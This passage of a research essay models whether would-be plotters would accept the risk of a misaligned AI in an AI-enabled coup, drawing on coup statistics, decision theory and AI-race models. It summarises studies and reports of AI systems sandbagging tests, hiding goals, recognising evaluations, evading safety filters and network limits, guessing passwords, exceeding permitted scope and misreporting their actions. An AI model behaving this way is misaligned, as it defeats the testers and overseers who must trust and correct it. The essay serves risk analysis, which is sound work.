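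Senior officers have an advantage because they have the connections to persuade others that the coup has already won. In Singh's data, attempts from the top of the armed forces, usually by generals, succeeded roughly two-thirds of the time. Attempts by majors and colonels succeeded about two-fifths of the time, and those by captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers less than a third. Albrecht and colleagues drew the line between top and bottom differently but also found that coups from the top were much more likely to succeed.

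Two Japanese cases show how cautious coup plotters can be. In the early 1930s a society of middle-ranking officers planned to massacre the country's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas, but gave up when they realised that senior generals had withdrawn support or would resist. In February 1936 junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo, but then became almost paralysed whenever they met senior officers. When the army turned against them, they did not fight to the end, even though they probably faced a firing squad.

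The officers of 1936 are a counterexample to gambling for resurrection, because they stopped fighting even though they had every reason to continue. The earlier group was careful about whether it would win but indifferent to how many people it killed, so a plotter's caution doesn't necessarily show concern for other people's lives. Plotters like the earlier group would worry about a misaligned AI only as far as it threatened them.

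Orbach doubts that Singh's account fits every country. Seven of Singh's eight case studies are Ghanaian and the eighth is Soviet, and his data begin in 1950. In the German army in July 1944, both the conspirators and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. When the conspirators' bomb failed to kill him, their claim to have the whole army behind them was no longer credible. The emperor's opposition had a similar effect in Tokyo in 1936. These objections concern what made officers expect one side to win, and do not suggest that officers ignored the odds.

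### Whether plotters respond to obstacles

If plotters were reckless, making coups harder would produce more failures but about as many attempts. Jonathan Powell, who helped compile the main list of coups, examined this in his 2012 paper *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*. He expected counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides armed power among rival forces, to reduce attempts by making it harder for soldiers to coordinate. He expected generous military budgets to make soldiers less willing to attempt a coup but more likely to succeed if they did, because the money would also make the army more capable.

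Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, summarised his earlier finding as showing that counterbalancing makes it harder to attempt a coup. His dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), also concluded that measures to prevent coups are effective.

This is consistent with plotters being cautious but does not prove it. Obstacles might lead an officer to decide his chances are too poor, or they might stop him from finding enough accomplices to attempt a coup. The distinction matters for AI because a shortage of accomplices would not stop a plotter who needs few of them, though poor odds might still deter him.

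Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only if they get a clear opportunity, and that safeguards could prevent such opportunities. This is more hopeful than the picture of the determined gambler, since it implies that many potential plotters would never begin. But opportunities can close, and a leader who had no plan until a crisis put a powerful AI system within reach might have only weeks to act. That leader would have done no private testing, while someone who had wanted power for years could have prepared.

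Past success also seems to encourage new attempts. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, Singh found that armed forces that had staged a successful coup were much more likely to try again. Officers may be learning that coups work, or the weak institutions that allowed the first coup may have persisted.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. Zhu used their updated list in May 2024 and found 245 successes in 491 attempts, also just under half. Other researchers have made their own lists.

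| List | Years | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–May 2024 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

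The lists differ partly because the researchers define success differently. Albrecht and colleagues require plotters to hold power for ten days instead of seven. Marshall and Marshall list many more failed attempts than other researchers covering the same years. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would substantially revise their list, so their figures may change.

A success rate of one half is high for something that can get plotters executed, which suggests that they choose their moment. Zhu argues that they must be highly selective, because the 491 attempts amount to only about 4% of the more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) since 1950. But the rarity of coups mostly shows that the great majority of officers do not attempt them, and it is much weaker evidence about the judgement of the few who do.

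Success rates also vary widely between countries and periods. In Zhu's table, plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and 8 of 12 in Thailand, but in none of 13 in Venezuela. Powell and Thyne found that the success rate declined until the turn of the century, but that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

### The break-even rule

A simple rule connects the chance of success to what the plotter stands to gain and lose. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds. As before, W is the gain from success and P is the loss from failure. Attempting the coup is worth pW − (1 − p)P on average, and not attempting it is worth nothing. The plotter should therefore go ahead if

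p > P/(W + P)

If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the plotter needs a chance of success above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% if failure would be three times as bad as success would be good, and falls to 25% if success would be three times as good as failure would be bad.

Zhu argues that nobody can precisely measure the gain from a successful coup (W) or the loss from a failed one (P), and treats the two as roughly equal. This gives a threshold of 50%, close to the observed success rate, but the match depends on that assumption. By the rule, a senior officer with more to lose than to gain should not attempt a coup with an even chance of success.

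A plotter who is already in danger needs a lower chance of success to go ahead. If W is the gain from success, P is the penalty for failure and x is the expected penalty for giving up, the required chance falls to (P − x)/(W + P). With W = 1 and P = 3, it is 75% if the plotter can withdraw safely, 50% if x is 1 and 25% if x is 2.

The rule also gives a rough idea of how much risk of misalignment a plotter would tolerate. Suppose an AI system would win the coup 90% of the time if it were loyal, and that betrayal by the AI would be as bad for the plotter as defeat. The chance of success is then 0.9 × (1 − m), where m is the chance of misalignment. A plotter who needs a 50% chance of success would go ahead with m as high as 44%, and one who needs 75% would go ahead with m up to about 17%. These are upper limits for a plotter who can't test the AI any further. A plotter with more time would normally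 keep testing.

### Why the average does not show what plotters accept

Plotters may accept much more or much less than a 50% risk of failure, even if half of their coups succeed. Suppose one group attempts any coup with at least a 30% chance, and its actual chances are spread evenly between 30% and 70%. Half of its coups will succeed. The same is true of a stricter group that refuses anything below 50% and never gets a better chance than that, and of a third group that believes each of its plots has an 80% chance when it really has 50%.

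The average chance of success is the same in all three cases, but the groups would treat an AI system very differently. The argument depends on the marginal plotter, who only just decides to act, but the average also includes many plotters whose chances were far better than they required.

In the model in Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026), plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. Every coup would then happen when the prospects only just justify the risk, so the average success rate would reflect how much risk plotters accept for the reward. Capozza thinks this explains why the rate has stayed near one-half even though coups have become much rarer.

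His reasoning would hold if a plotter's chances improved gradually while he waited, but they can change suddenly. A dictator's heart attack may turn a hopeless plan into a very good one overnight. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters' chances collapsed just before they launched their coup.

Venezuela's plotters failed thirteen times in a row. If each attempt had a true 50% chance of success, the probability of that would be about one in 8,000. This figure exaggerates the surprise, since Venezuela stands out partly because it has the worst record among countries with many attempts, but the failures are still hard to explain as bad luck. The plotters either accepted poor odds or misjudged them.

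The differences in success rates by rank also have two possible explanations, and the rates alone can't show which is right. If Capozza is right, generals succeed two-thirds of the time because they have about twice as much to lose as to gain and so insist on good odds, while junior soldiers succeed less than a third of the time because they could gain more than twice what they could lose and so accept worse odds. But generals might instead have the same threshold as everyone else and get better opportunities because other officers listen to them.

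### How plotting selects for optimists and risk-takers

Coup plotters may be less cautious than the average officer. Jeff Colgan argued in *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013) that because revolutions are dangerous and often fail, the people who attempt them tend to tolerate risk and want great changes. He found that leaders who came to power by overthrowing a government and then transformed their countries were more likely than others to get into international conflicts. One of his examples is Muammar Gaddafi, who took power in a coup in 1969. But most coup leaders do not transform their countries, so the finding covers only some of them.

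In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam used biographical information on more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. Those most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. The leaders without combat experience may have learned to think of force as a useful tool without learning what can go wrong when people use it. Many coup plotters have also served without seeing combat. Someone who has only seen an AI system perform in exercises might make the same mistake.

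Both studies cover people who reached power, so they leave out the plotters whom governments caught or killed. They also measure willingness to start international disputes. Someone can be bold towards a neighbouring state and still plan meticulously, so neither study shows that risk-takers would test an AI carelessly.

Selection can produce recklessness even among careful people. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers a group in which any member can take some action alone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action is a good idea. The person who acts will be the one with the most favourable estimate, which is likely to be too favourable. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that someone will act when nobody should.

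Suppose twenty people could each use an AI system to seize power, and the true chance that the system is misaligned is 30%. Each person makes an independent estimate of that chance, and the estimates are normally distributed around 30% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Each would go ahead only if they estimated the risk at below 10%. Any one person has only about a 2% chance of making an estimate that low, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 37%. With fifty people it is 68%. Whoever acts would face at least three times the risk they thought they were taking, even though nobody in the example likes risk.

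This example may overstate the problem. It assumes that all twenty people want power and have no moral objection to a coup, and that their errors are independent. If they all relied on the same published tests, they would tend to make the same errors. The number of people who could carry out an AI-enabled coup may also be very small.

An ordinary plot has some protection against the curse because the plotter has to win over officers who judge the odds for themselves, and each refusal gives the plotter a second opinion. The protection is imperfect because plotters approach friends who already think as they do, but it probably stops many foolish plans. Someone who could replace the officers with AI would not need anyone's agreement, so the most optimistic person could act alone.

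### Officers who expect a purge

The break-even rule assumes that people care only about average gains and losses, but psychologists have found that most do not. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine choosing between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. Most chose the certain gain, although the gamble was worth more on average. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose the gamble, although it was worse on average.

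According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation. They feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so they avoid bets that give them equal chances of winning or losing the same amount. But they often take risks to avoid a certain loss.

Suppose an officer who is secure in his post would gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 10 from a failed one. Under the break-even rule, he should act if his chance of success is above 50%. A second officer is about to be dismissed in a purge and would lose 5 if he did nothing. A successful coup would only let him keep his post, and he would lose 10 if it failed, so his break-even chance is also 50%.

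In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people feel losses about 2.25 times as strongly as gains, and that a loss twice as large feels somewhat less than twice as bad. With those figures, and leaving aside how people weigh probabilities, the secure officer would need a 69% chance of success and the threatened one only 46%. Prospect theory thus predicts that the two differ mainly because the secure officer is more cautious than the rule recommends, while the threatened officer is only slightly bolder.

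The estimates come from people choosing between modest sums of money, often imaginary ones, and an officer risking execution may think very differently. Real coups don't provide a clean test either. Amin in 1971 and the Turkish officers in 2016 acted when they expected to lose their posts, but a purge also makes plotting more attractive under the break-even rule, because it makes doing nothing worse.

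Kahneman and Tversky found that people give too much weight to small probabilities when someone tells them the odds. A plotter who reads that a system has a 2% chance of being misaligned might worry more than the number justifies. But in 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn the odds by trying something repeatedly tend to give rare events too little weight. A plotter who tests an AI in private learns the odds this way, so a long run of good behaviour could make a rare failure seem impossible.

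### How plotters vet their accomplices

Researchers have not observed coup plotters judging a risk like misalignment. The nearest precedent is how plotters decide whom to trust, since an accomplice, like a misaligned AI, can pretend to be loyal and then betray the plot.

Researchers know surprisingly little about how people plot coups. Plotters rarely keep records, and those who succeed have reasons to exaggerate how united they were. Luttwak advises plotters to rely on personal ties, but also to limit the damage a disloyal recruit can do in case some of the vetting fails. He recommends that they share information only by word of mouth and only with people who need it, and that they arrange their contacts so that recruits at the edge of the plot cannot lead the authorities to those at the centre.

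Criminals, like coup plotters, need to know whom they can trust. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta describes how they may ask a newcomer to commit a crime, which an undercover police officer would usually have to refuse, or to share information that would incriminate him. Plotters can similarly have an officer do something that would send him to prison if the plot were discovered, so that his safety depends on theirs. An AI system offers no comparable guarantee, because it has no career to lose and may not care about being punished.

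Even a sincere accomplice can change sides. According to Orbach, people who had supported the conspiracy against Hitler began to desert it on 20 July 1944, when German radio announced that he had survived. They may have been sincere when they joined, but they had supported a coup they expected to win, and questioning them beforehand would not have shown how they would behave when it was failing.

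People have plotted coups even though governments uncover many plots before an attempt begins. This suggests that plotters have accepted a considerable danger of betrayal or failed to see it. The share of plots uncovered doesn't measure how often plotters are betrayed, however, because informers cause only some of the discoveries.

A plotter who thinks this way might find a fairly dangerous AI reassuring. Someone who is 95% sure of each of ten accomplices has only a 60% chance that all ten are loyal, if their loyalties are independent, so a single AI system with a 10% chance of misalignment looks safer. The plotter could also test the AI thousands of times without revealing the plan, whereas even hinting at it to a colonel gives him something to report.

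Comparing a misaligned AI to a disloyal accomplice is misleading, because an accomplice usually does limited harm. He may expose the plot or keep one battalion in barracks, but the other battalions may still carry on. If one AI system runs the drones, communications and planning, a hidden fault in its goals affects all of them at once. A disloyal colonel also wants familiar things, such as safety, money or promotion, so a plotter with years of experience of soldiers has some idea of what to look for, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that are hiding their aims.

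## What shorter testing leaves undetected in an AI system

At the learning rate in the model's worked case (k = 0.5 a month), a week of testing removes about 11% of the remaining risk. If the AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned at the start, the first week lowers that chance by more than five percentage points and the twelfth by only one and a half. Some evidence about real systems comes from developers' fairly detailed accounts of their testing, and from experiments in which researchers gave testers a fixed number of hours to find planted faults.

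### What developers test, and which parts take time

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 system, a safety report published in July, describes such testing in detail. Testers put fixed sets of scenarios to the system and used software to hold long, probing conversations with it. They also studied the activity inside its network and reviewed transcripts from its training. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, and software produced tens of thousands more. People inside and outside the company also tried early versions in ordinary work. Anthropic puts the expert time at "many person-days". A small group of plotters could probably find that much time, but they would have more trouble getting the tools unless they already worked for an AI company.

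Many of these tests can run side by side. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an earlier system, Claude Mythos Preview, before letting its staff use it as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools). According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's findings, a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the system under monitoring. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions.

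Trial use takes longer because serious faults can be rare. Opus 5 tried to get around a safety filter or a network restriction, or to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored internally. An early version started guessing passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.

If a fault appears once in 10,000 responses, testers need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A company whose staff generate a million responses a day would have that many within an hour, but three plotters generating a thousand a day between them would need a month. They could test faster by having software invent tasks, but the AI might realise that the tasks were not real.

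Correcting a fault also takes time, because the steps have to happen in order. Engineers must find the cause, retrain the system and then test the new version, since retraining may have caused a different fault. Even if a plotter hires more testers, they can't test a correction until engineers have made it.

### How testers did against planted faults

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, run with the UK government's AI Security Institute, on whether testers could catch AI systems that deliberately do badly in tests. One team prepared five systems, two of which hid some of their ability. A second team of three or four people had to identify which ones were doing this.

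In a practice round with easier systems, the testers had 40 person-hours and missed one of two faulty systems. In the real game they began with 160 person-hours, roughly a working week each. They could question the systems and examine their internals but not train them. They judged only one of the five systems correctly. They gave each of the three sound systems a more than 90% chance of being faulty, and the only system they were confident in recommending for use was faulty.

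The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the systems. They raised their estimated probability of a fault from 25% to 96% for the faulty system they had recommended, but lowered it from 93% to 49% for the other faulty system, so they still caught only one of the two. Overall, they judged two of the five systems correctly.

Some of the testers' mistakes came from lack of time. They never used their new method on one of the systems without a fault, or on the hacking exercises in which the second faulty system underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later concluded that doing so would probably have corrected both judgements, giving the testers four correct out of five. A few more days might therefore have helped a great deal, but only once the testers had the right kind of access, since after the first 160 hours they were confident and wrong.

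The game can't supply a value for k. It had one team of testers and ten systems, counting the practice round, and the second phase changed both the time and the access. The researchers also planted the faults, which may make them harder to find than faults that arise by accident.

One encouraging result for a plotter is that training a faulty system on a single correct example of a task always brought out its hidden ability, so testers could remove the fault without first detecting it. This worked for tasks with clear right answers, but nobody has a correct example of an AI seizing a country and then handing it over as instructed, so a plotter could not train a system on one.

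In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with an AI system as the tester. They built 56 systems, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The tester investigated each system up to a fixed limit, then made ten guesses about its habit, and succeeded if any was right. This is a generous standard, since a real tester would not know which guess to believe.

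| What the tester used | Runs that found the habit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus a tool meant to make systems more honest | 22.3% |
| Average across all tools, hardest group of systems | 22.2% |

The honesty tool did harm partly because systems confessed to faults they did not have, and the tester went after them.

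The experiment did not vary the time allowed, but it shows how much repetition could achieve. In one group of systems with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the tester found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes a system's internal activity in words. At those rates, ten more runs by conversation alone would have slightly less than an even chance of finding the bias, while a single run with the tool would have an 88% chance. A plotter could spend weeks learning almost nothing with the wrong method and might then learn a lot in a day after obtaining the right one, so k probably moves in jumps.

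Training an AI system to hide its purpose may itself make later testing less reliable, including the plotter's own.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. The model did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to carry out. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a system on safety grounds.

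Testing close to the planned release therefore changed a decision, at some commercial cost. The press accounts don't report when the testers found the problems, so k can't be estimated from this case either. The faults also showed up as worse results than the previous version's, whereas a system with a well-hidden goal might have scored as well as before.

The case suggests that a change of system can undo earlier gains in safety. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra kept within its authorised scope better than the previous system and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. By the end of the month, OpenAI was shelving the next version, partly because it went beyond its authorised scope.

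GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a system within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A plotter wants an AI that pushes through obstacles, and could easily mistake this fault for a strength.

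### Systems that recognise tests

The learning rate would not stay constant if a misaligned system behaved well whenever it recognised a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that the most advanced systems can often recognise tests, and offers a standard way to measure this. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of Claude systems that found internal signs that the systems recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, 16% of a test of destructive behaviour, and under 1% of real conversations with users.

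A system's ability to recognise a test weakens the test only if it changes the system's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some cases when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its tendency to remark that it was in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research in which systems that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, but also an experiment in which the size and direction of the effect varied between systems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that another study found such remarks had little effect on behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the system seemed to recognise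 the evaluation.

Remarks are also an incomplete guide, because a system can recognise a test without mentioning it. Opus 5 voiced suspicions less often than three other recent Claude systems, and Anthropic could not explain why. When Anthropic studied the system's internals, it still found cases in which Opus 5 showed unspoken awareness that something was grading its work.

A clean test result is weak evidence that a system is sound if a misaligned system would recognise nearly all the tests. Suppose a misaligned system misbehaves in half of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does, while a sound system always behaves well. The plotter initially sees a 50% risk that the system is misaligned, then gets ten clean results. If a misaligned system would recognise 16% of the tests, the risk falls below half a percent. If it would recognise 95%, the risk is still 44% after ten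 clean results and 7% after a hundred. If it would recognise every test, clean results would not change the risk at all.

Testing would therefore still work if AI systems recognised tests at the measured rates. But coup rehearsals, the tests that matter most to a plotter, are probably among the easiest to recognise, because ordinary users do not ask an AI to take control of an army. The calculation also treats each test as independent, but a system that recognises one rehearsal is likely to recognise the next.

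Correcting an AI system can make its remaining faults harder to detect. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the systems more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from the systems recognising that they were being tested. If so, each round of correction makes the next round of tests less reliable.

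In a passage quoted by the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The evidence for this comes largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the system to avoid detection. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, GPT-6 Astra broke fewer restrictions than its predecessor.

Better methods may let shorter testing detect more. AI Brief (2026) summarises an OpenAI method that uses about 1.3 million anonymised past conversations to predict how a system will behave after release. OpenAI says that systems are less likely to recognise this as a test. A plotter could use a similar method to test how a system handles everyday tasks, but not how it would behave in a coup, because there are no records of past AI-enabled coups.

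### A floor under the risk

Suppose that testing can't reduce the chance of misalignment below some floor, f, however long it lasts. Each month then removes a share only of the risk above f, so the plotter gains less from waiting. Working through the same comparison of benefit and cost as before gives

m* with a floor = m* without a floor + f × k/(h + k)

For the worked case (k = 0.5, a starting risk of 50% and all payoffs equal to 1), the table compares a patient plotter, whose discovery rate is 0.01 a month, with a hurried one, whose rate is 0.2 a month.

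| Floor (f) | Patient plotter: risk on acting | Patient plotter: months of testing | Hurried plotter: risk on acting | Hurried plotter: months of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6.5 | 29% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 22% | 5.9 | 43% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 41% | 4.3 | 50% | 0 |

Without a floor, the hurried plotter accepts about fifteen times as much risk as the patient one. The ratio falls to two with a floor of 20% and to 1.2 with a floor of 40%. The gap narrows more slowly, from 27 percentage points to 21 and then to 9. So haste still matters at a moderate floor, but much of the risk would remain however carefully the plotter prepared.

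A high floor should also deter plotters if they know about it. A 20% floor lowers the patient plotter's expected payoff from 0.84 to 0.48 and the hurried plotter's from 0.14 to 0.03. At 40%, the hurried plotter gains nothing on average by acting.

The floor probably varies from person to person. An executive who can study and retrain a system might face a floor of 5%, and a general who can only give it instructions might face one of 20%. If the discovery rate is also 0.01 for the general's plot and 0.05 for the executive's, the general would test for nearly six months and act at a 22% risk, while the executive would test for about three months and act at 14%. In this example, better access lowers the risk more than extra time does.

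Plotters may not know that the risk has a floor. If the floor is 20% and both plotters in the table assume it is zero, the hurried one acts after 1.1 months, believing the risk is 29% when it is 37%. The patient one acts after 6.5 months, believing the risk is 2% when it is 21%. The patient plotter has the safer system but underestimates its risk by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the hurried one.

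## Whether conspirators would accept more risk than open developers

If the risk can't be reduced below some minimum, that limit applies to lawful companies as much as to plotters. Companies also have reasons to hurry, since rivals are building similar systems and the first to succeed may gain an advantage that others can't overcome. Few developers can test for as long as they like, so to find out how much risk a conspiracy adds, we have to compare plotters with developers who are already racing.

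### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

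A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same level of safety, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, so it costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

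s = μ/(en)

With n teams and enmity e, the chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams or more enmity make a disaster more likely, while a higher μ makes it less likely because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of a disaster when μ is 2.

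| Number of teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions. But full information isn't always the worst case. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if two teams know each other's capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

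Secrecy has one advantage, since lawful developers won't cut their precautions to beat a plot they don't know about. But the plotter can still read about the developers' progress and hurry because of it.

### A rival in place of the police

The testing formula can describe a race as well as a plot. Let r be the chance per month that a rival gets there first, in place of the discovery rate h, and let L be the loss from coming second, in place of the punishment P. The risk of misalignment that an open developer accepts is then

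m* = r/(r + k) × (W + L)/(W + M)

Losing the race is usually much less bad than prison, since the company may still have a good business. Suppose L is 0.2, the learning rate k is 0.5, and W and M are both 1, as in the worked case. At r = 0.05, the developer tests for 4.4 months and accepts a 5% risk. At r = 0.2, it tests for 2.1 months and accepts a 17% risk. A plotter with a discovery rate of 0.05 and no rivals accepts a 9% risk. The developer would accept that same risk at an r of about 0.09, which gives a rival roughly a two-in-three chance of finishing within a year.

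The fraction (W + L)/(W + M) corresponds to enmity in the race model. It is 0.6 for this developer, 1 for a plotter who fears arrest and betrayal equally, and 2 for a plotter who fears arrest three times as much as betrayal. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1 because a team with such a value would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

A plotter inside an AI company could lose to a rival as well as to the police. Adding both dangers to the comparison of benefit and cost gives

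m* = [h(W + P) + r(W + L)] / [(h + r + k)(W + M)]

The table compares an open developer with a plotter in the same race whose discovery rate is 0.05.

| Chance per month that a rival gets there first (r) | Risk the open developer accepts | Risk the plotter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 23% |

In a slow race, the plotter accepts about eight times as much risk as the developer, but in a fast race only about a third more. The conspiracy adds five to nine percentage points to the accepted risk in all three rows of the table, though in a fast race the race itself adds more than the conspiracy does.

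A lead over rivals would also lower the open developer's accepted risk more than the plotter's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should try to stay well ahead in AI, partly because it could then use some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a government would use its lead this way. If it did, the open developer would move from the bottom row of the table to the top, and its accepted risk would fall from 17% to 1%. The plotter's would fall only from 23% to 10%, because a technical lead would not protect the plotter from the police.

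The formula gives the risk of each launch, but a race and a plot also differ in what happens when someone fails. No system is launched if a plot is discovered, but a developer loses a race only when a rival launches first, and the rival's system may also be misaligned. If every developer in the race accepts a 17% risk, the first launch has a 17% chance of being misaligned. In the worked case, a plot with no rivals and a discovery rate of 0.05 has a 7.7% chance, once begun, of ending in a misaligned launch. So a fast, lawful race could be more dangerous than a single unhurried conspiracy.

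Distrust makes the race more dangerous. Suppose the developer at r = 0.2 thinks a rival's AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that a takeover by the rival's AI would be as bad as one by its own. The developer's expected loss from coming second then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and it accepts a 23% risk. Developers who believe they are more careful than their rivals can therefore persuade themselves to hurry.

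Governments might care even more about losing. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. An official who thought defeat by a rival country was as bad as an AI takeover would have L = M = 1. At r = 0.2, that official would accept a 29% risk, the same as a plotter with a discovery rate of 0.2.

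These comparisons give developers and plotters the same M, which is probably unfair to many developers. A company's staff, customers and insurers have an interest in avoiding a disaster, and some of them can object before a launch. If their objections raised M from 1 to 9, the developer at r = 0.2 would accept a risk of about 3%. The plotter has deliberately avoided people who might raise M this way.

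### What the heads of AI companies say about the risk

Some of the people racing to build advanced AI have estimated the danger themselves. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before, put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. Both companies continued to build more capable systems.

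Amodei has since stopped giving such figures. In a CNN interview in September 2026, he said that a single percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said the chance of something going wrong would be very low if the industry and governments took the right path, and could be higher than the usual estimates if they took the wrong one. He also said he agreed more than he disagreed with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

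These figures are about as large as the risks that plotters accept in the worked cases, which weakens the idea that only desperate people would accept them. But unlike m*, they cover the whole industry over many years and include disasters that people cause deliberately with AI. A company head who thinks the total risk is 25% may believe that his own company adds very little to it, or even lowers it, because others would build the same systems less carefully.

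Amodei reasons partly in this way. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), he warned in the same interview that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of the technology, which would also make a bad outcome very likely. A plotter could say the same about a rival faction, and might be just as sincere. The difference is that other people can hear Amodei's argument and answer it before he acts.

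Open developers also differ greatly in how cautious they are. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working towards artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. With that many projects, the least cautious may determine how much risk everyone faces, just as the most optimistic of twenty possible plotters would. A careful plotter could well accept less risk than the most reckless lawful company.

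### Whether a plotter could pause

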